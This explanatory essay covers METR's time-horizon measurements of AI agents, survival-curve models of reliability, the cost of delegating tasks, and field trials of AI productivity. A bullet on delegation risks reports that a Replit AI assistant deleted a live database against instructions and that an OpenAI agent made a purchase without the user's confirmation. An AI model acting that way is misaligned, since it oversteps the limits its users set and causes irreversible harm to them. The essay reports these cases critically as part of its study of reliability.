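The 50% time horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A revised version of the paper adds OpenAI's o3, with about 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A straight line on the logarithmic chart accounts for at least 96% of the variation.

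At an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only about 15 minutes. Across the models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but it doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. The gap between the two horizons depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On these tasks, the log-odds of success fall by an average of roughly 0.6 each time task length doubles, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). At that rate, a task has to be about five times shorter to raise the odds of success from even (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%).

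Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling time more than any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and a test that happens to include many easy ones overstates every model's horizon. This raises the trend line without changing its slope. In its announcement, METR was fairly confident that the trend was one to four doublings a year. It calculated that even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the arrival of a given ability by only about two years, because a factor of ten is little more than three doublings.

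Horizons rose faster in 2024 and 2025 than before, and o3 lay clearly above the long-run trend, but the team had only seven frontier models from those two years and could not tell whether this was noise. METR later replaced some of the tasks and added others to make a suite called TH1.1. METR (2026) combined the new results with the old ones for the earliest models and found a doubling time of 196 days over the full period.

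The team also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did this in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from stopping too early, for example by submitting an answer without checking it. Newer models also read instructions more sensibly. When asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o once searched only among buildings completed that year, while o1-preview included older ones.

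### What a one-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person would need, not by how long an agent can run unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new results. An agent with a one-hour horizon may therefore take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. It is also possible for an agent to run all night on something a person would do in half an hour.

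METR also doesn't count repetition toward a task's length. It treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a manager could divide them among a thousand people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault and the next step depends on what the agent has already tried.

A model with a 50% success rate can also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. This is better for a firm than a 50% chance on every task, provided that the firm can learn which tasks belong to which group.

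Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks someone could pay for as separate projects take about an hour, which was roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. So the best model of early 2025 could finish about half of these tasks in software, as long as they were as tidy as METR's.

### How tidy the tasks were

METR's tasks differ from most office work. A program can score them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, one mistake rarely ruins the result, and very little changes while the agent is working. Any of these differences could make agents look more capable than they would be in a real job.

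To estimate the effect, the team listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change on their own, and no way to check an answer. Each HCAST and RE-Bench task got one point for every factor that applied. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If that relationship continued beyond the range of METR's tasks, a task with a messiness score of 9 would have a success rate nearly 50 percentage points lower than an average task of the same length. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to when an agent could do messy work of the same length.

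Progress on messier tasks was no slower, though. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. This supports applying METR's doubling time outside its own test, but the horizons themselves call for much more caution. The evidence covers only moderately messy tasks, and the team had picked the messiness factors partly because they seemed to cause trouble for current models.

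Making a task slower for people can even make it easier for an AI agent. In one test, an agent had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. When the researchers scrambled the file names and told the agent to look through the folder, the time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate improved from 34% to 50%. The original question included an abbreviation that did not appear in the right paper. o1 often searched for it, found nothing and guessed.

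### People who know the code

The team repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. The horizon again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

The difference probably comes from how the two benchmarks measure human time. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code. METR hired people without that preparation to repair four faults estimated to take under 15 minutes each, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates for two of the longer tasks were about right. Weaker models solve mainly the easy tasks, so their horizons came out far too short while those of stronger models did not, which makes the trend look steeper. For example, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks but 50 seconds on SWE-bench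 Verified.

The same problem appeared in METR's own work. The team gave five recent issues from one of its software projects to three models and to contractors. The project's maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before accepting. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

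The models' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Adding simple comments to ten files, one of the easiest jobs for the maintainers, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed an hour and a half, and no model did it properly in about 30 attempts. Contractors mostly lacked knowledge of the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but lost track of how the project fitted together.

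Five issues are too few for a reliable conversion rate, and METR had designed its main tasks, unlike these issues, to need little background. But on work that depends on knowing the business, a task that takes a contractor an hour may take an experienced employee only 3 to 12 minutes, so the horizon would be shorter when measured in that employee's time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a gap of that size would take 16 to 29 months to close. Because of this gap, METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

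### Other kinds of work

All this evidence came from software and research. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine benchmarks without running new experiments. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, the analysts assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
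| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance system) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

METR's own tasks were in the middle of the first group, with a horizon that had doubled about every four months since 2024. Agents that had to operate a computer through its screen or a browser were roughly two years behind. On one benchmark, many of their failures involved clicking in the wrong place. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

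Many of the human times behind this comparison are estimates. Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark and solved 24. He based the times for competitive programming on his own preparation for job interviews. For Tesla, METR used drivers' reports of how far a car went before somebody had to take over. METR called the result for any single benchmark "fairly noisy" and put more weight on the pattern across benchmarks.

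Measuring AI by task length sometimes fails because length has little to do with difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and still 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Most of the questions concern a few moments, however long the video is. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. Forecasters can't use a task's length or price to predict when AI will be able to do it until someone has shown that longer tasks are harder for AI in that kind of work.

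The benchmarks may also over-represent abilities that improve quickly. Researchers tend to build tests for abilities they expect to improve soon, and developers can train models for anything easy to score. METR pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of these benchmarks covered. It expected horizons across the whole economy to differ by several orders of magnitude.

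### A Moore's law for agents?

When it published the results, METR (2025) described them as "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'". The label spread quickly, and AI Digest titled an interactive page about the trend *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*. The comparison is easy to understand because both Moore's chart and METR's put very different products on one scale, show a nearly straight line when that scale is logarithmic, and are tempting to extrapolate. Kwa's team extended METR's line to month-long software tasks, and its central estimate for when AI could complete them at a 50% success rate was mid-2029.

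The trend's weakest point is its unit, human time, which METR measured differently for different tasks. It used its own staff for tasks of seconds, contractors for tasks of minutes and hours, and a fixed figure for RE-Bench. In its recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That share is presumably smaller on longer tasks. As the SWE-bench comparison showed, an error that varies with task length changes the doubling time, so METR's assurance about tenfold errors applies only if the error is the same at every task length.

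Unlike a transistor count, a time horizon could become infinite. If a system could do everything that experts can, at the required success rate, no task would be too long for it. Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend line would have to bend upwards before such a system arrived, however regular it had been until then.

From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizon doubled almost 11 times, a longer record than Moore had in 1965, when he had seen fewer than six doublings. But about eight of the 11 had taken place by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (arithmetic), and the earliest models' results depend almost entirely on SWAA questions that take people seconds. Some of those are multiple choice, with a one in four chance of guessing correctly. The data on longer tasks were also thin. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks took people between one and four hours.

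The team first measured only models from 2023 onwards. It then wrote the SWAA questions, which let it check whether the recent trend, extended backwards, fitted earlier models it had not yet tested. On the longer tasks alone, the horizon had doubled every 172 days since 2023, compared with every 207 days over the whole period. That difference is within the margin of error, which makes the early part of the record more convincing. Using only models from 2024, however, the team got a doubling time of about three months, so how steady the rate appears depends on which years are included.

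In 2025 METR could suggest causes for the trend but had no explanation as exact as Dennard's for transistors and, unlike Moore in 1975, no estimates of how much each cause contributed. Since GPT-2, the leading models' training compute had doubled more than 13 times and their horizon had doubled about 11 times. The two rose nearly in step, but any two quantities that grow steadily will appear to do so. Developers had also begun to train models specifically to take many actions in a row. Kwa's team could not tell whether this would keep raising the growth rate or had given a one-time boost. The team expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and expected AI systems that help with AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours.

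## Since May 2025: reliability, and when it pays to hand a task over

At its 50% time horizon, an AI model fails as often as it succeeds. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart based on 50% success gives no information about reliable performance, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success.

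Marcus is right about the missing data, but not every firm needs a 99% success rate. The rate a firm needs depends on what it costs to check the work and what happens when a mistake gets through, so 30% is enough for some tasks and 96% is barely enough for others.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 20 steps and every one has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the whole task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. With 100 steps, even 99% per step gives only a 37% chance of finishing.

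Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's first results using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something still working will fail in the next moment. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in the next moment after a thousand years than after one.

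For an AI agent, Ord measured time by the minutes a person would need for the work. If each of those minutes adds the same risk of failure, the probability of success is

p = 2^(−t / T50)

Here t is the length of the task and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

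Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate:

t = T50 × log2(1 / p)

The table applies it to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The last two columns show how long the horizon at the higher success rate would take to reach 16 hours. One assumes a doubling time of seven months, as in METR's full record, and the other assumes 3.6 months, which lies between METR's estimates for models since 2024. All the figures are calculated.

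| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 h 9 min | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 h 26 min | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 min | 22 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds | 34 months | 66 months |

Going from 50% to 99% reliability takes 6.1 doublings. Each further "nine", such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten, which adds 12 or 23 months.

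The formula would also explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. If developers halve an agent's hazard rate, the agent can complete tasks twice as long at every success rate.

### How well the half-life formula fits

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured value was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But across the models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with three times under the formula.

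Claude Mythos Preview shows the same gap. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, whereas the formula gives about 5 hours for a 50% horizon of 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so the true 50% horizon could be longer, which would make the formula even less accurate. A firm that wants 80% reliability should therefore divide the 50% horizon by about five.

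Fergus Hamilton tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in January 2026. It adds one parameter, κ, that lets the hazard rate rise or fall as the task goes on:

p = 2^(−(t / T50)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life formula. A value below 1 looks like a hazard rate that falls with time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up his hypothesis of a constant hazard rate.

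The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and an enormous one at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, three curves give these results (calculated):

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life formula | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 6.1 |
| Logistic curve with METR's average slope | 3 h 14 min | 5 min | 7.7 |
| Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds | 10.2 |

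If the time horizon doubles every seven months, reaching 99% reliability would take 43, 54 or 71 months, depending on the curve used. The logistic curve comes closest to the measured 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, but this isn't independent evidence for that curve, because METR uses a logistic curve to calculate its horizons.

More data could narrow the range, but they would be hard to collect. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are difficult to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has not measured this.

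The data on short tasks also don't allow a precise estimate of the 99% horizon for current models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. The 99% horizons of 14 and 5 minutes in the table both fall in this range, where a tiny change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

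### Can agents recover from mistakes?

The half-life formula fits a task in which one failed step makes the whole task fail. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back to fix it, which could greatly improve their chance of finishing. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing them all. If it finds and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps end in failure, and its chance of finishing rises to 82%.

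In METR's data, people seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also offered a simpler explanation, which is that the human data combine people of different ability, and most of the successes on the longest tasks may come from the most able people.

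The same thing can happen when tasks differ in difficulty. Imagine an agent whose half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 28% of all four-hour tasks. If the half-life formula held for the mixture, the agent would complete 8% of eight-hour tasks (0.28²), but it completes 13%, almost all of them from the easier half. The agent's hazard rate appears to fall, although it is constant on every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

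Zhao proved that curves of the kind METR and Hamilton fitted can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes as it works, however many tasks they include. Agents whose risk falls can produce the same curve as agents whose risk stays constant or even rises, if the tasks vary enough in difficulty.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at the same one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours. If it rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours.

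Zhao made this comparison with METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five best models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise over at least part of the task. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This preprint has a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. Its conclusions hold only if repeated runs are independent and a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. But longer tasks may be harder per minute, and to find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths. The evidence so far doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

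An agent's failures on repeated attempts are far from random. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian observed that all of a system's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In an analysis Zhao also cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four, a task had to be only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Under the half-life formula with equally difficult tasks, it would have to be four times shorter. An agent that has completed a task once will probably complete it again, so a firm learns a good deal from a trial.

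### When delegation pays

Whether a given success rate is good enough is a question of cost. Suppose that a person would do a task for H dollars, an AI run costs A, and checking the result costs C. If the check reveals a failure, the person does the task after all. The average cost of delegation is then

A + C + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H if

p > (A + C) / H

If a task costs $400 when a person does it, and an agent's attempt costs $20 to run and $100 to check, delegating the task saves money when the agent's chance of success, p, is above 0.30. The firm therefore still saves money if the agent fails on two tasks out of three.

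Without a check, the firm pays for every mistake in full. If a failure costs L dollars, including the cost of putting it right, delegation pays when

p > 1 − (H − A) / L

If L is $10,000, the same task needs a success rate above 0.96. The table shows the calculated average cost of each option. Having a person do the work costs $400 in every case.

| Success rate | With a check | Without a check |
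|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 | $7,020 |
| 50% | $320 | $5,020 |
| 90% | $160 | $1,020 |
| 96% | $136 | $420 |
| 99% | $124 | $120 |

When the agent succeeds 96% of the time, delegating without checking almost breaks even, but checking the work is still much cheaper. The firm in this example should keep checking until the agent succeeds about 99% of the time. The 96% threshold matters mainly when nobody can check the work in time, such as when an agent answers customers directly.

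We can estimate dates by combining these formulas with the half-life formula. Suppose the $400 pays for four hours of work. An agent has a 30% chance of completing a four-hour task when its 50% horizon is about 2.3 hours, which was GPT-5's horizon in August 2025. To succeed 96% of the time, it needs a horizon of about 72 hours. These horizons are five doublings apart, or 18 months at the faster pace and 35 months at the slower one. With METR's logistic slope, the gap is closer to seven doublings, or two to four years. So the firm could hand over the task years earlier if it had a cheap way to check the result.

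Three complications affect the thresholds in practice:

- People make mistakes too. If the person would also cause a $10,000 failure 3% of the time, the threshold for unchecked delegation drops from 0.96 to 0.93.
- Checks miss things. If a reviewer overlooks one failure in ten and each of those costs $10,000, the threshold for checked delegation rises from 0.30 to 0.79.
- Some damage happens before anyone can check. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They also cite an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

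The quality of the check therefore matters more than its cost. In software, automated tests can catch many errors at almost no cost, and a developer can undo a bad change. A reviewer of a legal opinion may have to repeat much of the research to find a missing precedent. METR's success rates come from tasks that resemble the software case, since a program can score every one. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, warns against reading too much even into the 80% horizons, partly because mistakes carry a penalty in few of the tasks. A firm can get an estimate of p from METR's chart, but it has to work out C and L itself.

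Cheaper AI would not change the decision much. If the run in the example were free, the threshold with a check would fall only from 0.30 to 0.25, because checking is most of the cost.

In the example, trying again after a failure is worthwhile only if the second attempt has a chance of success above 0.30, just as for the first. But many failures come from tasks that a model never completes, which make up a third of those near GPT-5's horizon. If each attempt at the third with mixed results has a 50% chance, a second attempt after a failure succeeds only about one time in six (calculated). The firm should then give the task to a person, or at least change the instructions before running the agent again.

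### The case that delegation will widen every year

If the costs of checking and of mistakes stay about the same, each task has a fixed success rate above which it is worth delegating. As AI's success rates rise, more tasks cross their thresholds each year, starting with those that are easy to check. Delegation would then spread gradually through a firm.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT research group FutureTech. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of these tasks, and had five models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers in more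 than 60,000 evaluations.

The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer met the minimum requirements and the firm could use it without edits. An 8 meant that it matched the quality of an average worker, and a 9 meant that it was better than that. Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The share that scored at least 7 ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks that involve text.

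Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to more than 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace continues, the researchers project that by 2030 success rates will reach 88% to 97% at the minimum standard, depending on task length, and 85% to 96% at the standard of an average worker. Success rates at the average standard could be close to 100% by 2035.

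Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. Under the half-life formula, the same increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to less than 1% (0.6¹⁰). Newer models also outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, and contrast it with crashing waves, in which AI quickly goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length.

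Time horizons are a poor summary of this kind of work because the curve is so flat that a small gain in success corresponds to a huge change in task length. The task length at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but for that reason this doesn't show faster progress than METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the best models never got beyond tasks of about five minutes. Giving an agent shorter pieces of work can make it a lot more reliable on METR's tasks, but would help a firm much less on the office tasks in this study.

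One reason for the difference may be the form of the tasks. Each model received all the information it needed in the prompt and gave a single answer of at most 700 words. It did not have to open files, use other software or ask a colleague. The researchers note that the word limit could have hurt performance on longer tasks, which would make the true curve even flatter. But a model also has fewer chances to go wrong in a two-page answer than in a week's work in a company's systems. The study covers only the part of a task that remains after somebody else has gathered the material, which is writing the result.

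The ratings are also based on reading the answers, not on using them. An experienced reader can tell whether an answer looks ready to use, but may miss a wrong figure that the firm would have discovered when it relied on the answer. Those are the errors that matter most when a firm hands over a task without checking the result.

The projection has its own weakness, since it extends about five quarters of data by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Progress on real work may already be slower than benchmarks suggest. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

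Even if the projection is right, a success rate of 88% would be high enough in the earlier example only if someone checks the work. With a check, handing over the task required a success rate of at least 30%. Without one, it required 96%, which only the shortest tasks would reach by 2030. At 88%, a firm that loses $10,000 from each failure would lose an average of $1,200 per task.

### Why a higher success rate may not be enough

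Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that the average success rate leaves out much of what a firm needs to know. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

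Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, changed the data format and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. It used the results to score consistency, robustness and predictability, and combined these scores into an overall measure of reliability. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

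Consistency of outcomes was low for all the models. The team calculated it as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time, and also if it fails every time. Four successes out of five score only 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The measure deliberately separates consistency from ability, so a weak model can score well by always failing on the same tasks. This may be one reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest another, that larger models know more ways to approach a problem and so vary more from run to run.

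This seems to conflict with METR's data, in which most repeated attempts ended the same way. But METR's tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so many of them are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. The Princeton results may be more informative about tasks near the limit of a model's ability, which are likely the ones firms are unsure about delegating.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency will disappear as models improve, but only for models with success rates close to 100%, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, a success rate of 88% would give a consistency score of 0.58, and 97% would give 0.88 (calculated). So if the MIT projection for 2030 came true, consistency would have to improve as well, though not necessarily enough for a firm to stop checking the work.

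Reliability had improved in some respects. The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer service tests, and most of their violations were not severe. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations. Agents usually coped with failing tools, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently, which is a problem for firms because their employees and customers phrase requests in different ways.

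The study has clear limits. Its two benchmarks cover little of what agents do at work, and the team used only one software setup for each. AI models judged the rule violations. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the results suggest. The team designed its reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, so agents could complete many more tasks than before while their reliability scores stayed flat.

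The researchers distinguish between an assistant, whose work a person approves before it takes effect, and an agent, whose output is final. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an agent. The researchers propose that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised work. Aviation has long set similar standards, and the US target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

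A firm can save a lot of money by knowing in advance which tasks an agent will fail. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 out of 100 of the $400 tasks from the earlier example. If the firm knows which ten the agent will fail, it can give those to people and leave the other 90 unchecked, for a total of $5,800. If it doesn't know, it has to check all 100 results and redo ten, which costs $16,000. Having people do everything would cost $40,000. Knowing which tasks the agent will fail therefore saves the firm $10,200, even though the agent's success rate is the same.

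An agent could provide some of that knowledge by reporting how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. But good calibration isn't enough to show which tasks to check. A model that reports 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user choose. For that, its confidence has to be higher on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench, but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

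## 2025 and 2026: results when AI did real work in firms

METR's time horizons leave out much of the work of using an agent, such as writing the instructions, waiting for the result, and repairing and maintaining it. Field studies include this work because they measure how long people take, or how much they finish, when they have AI tools in their normal jobs.

### A trial with experienced developers

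Early trials mostly favoured AI. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI features cut the time spent on a complex programming task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But the engineers all did the same laboratory task.

In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on work that developers wanted to do anyway. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in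 AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers estimated this quantity, with an adjustment for the difficulty of each task:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

AI increased the time developers took by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At these averages, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developers would guess 48. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off than the developers, forecasting average cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

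Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. This fits the gap METR had found between maintainers and contractors, because a developer who already knows the answer gains little from a tool that has to search for it.

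Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. The projects were old and averaged more than a million lines of code, and their maintainers had strict standards. AI might well save time in a small new project, or in code a developer has never seen. The researchers also had early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change on their own but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. Many of these attempts would pass an automated check that tests only whether the code works, but a maintainer would send them back.

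### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the raw results in METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026):

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
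| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

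This can strongly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves four of the five tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial includes only six tasks and shows a saving of about 8%.

Developers who worked with several agents at once also could not easily say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw figures were likely too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the speedup "material", which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The original note describes the data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

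METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, according to the summary in METR's *Research*. METR advises scepticism about the size of this effect, with good reason, since the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

People also use AI for things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours instead of 20, a tenfold speedup. If the dashboard is worth only three hours of the developer's time to the firm, the firm gains one hour, not 18. METR therefore distinguishes between the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the change in value.

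### Office work, judged by experts

In October 2025, two new benchmarks covered work beyond programming. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure how far AI can automate remote work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. These occupations came from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output.

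People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the 1,320 GDPval tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the document, spreadsheet, design or other product that the professional delivered. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and some take several weeks. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the model's product with the professional's without being told which was which.

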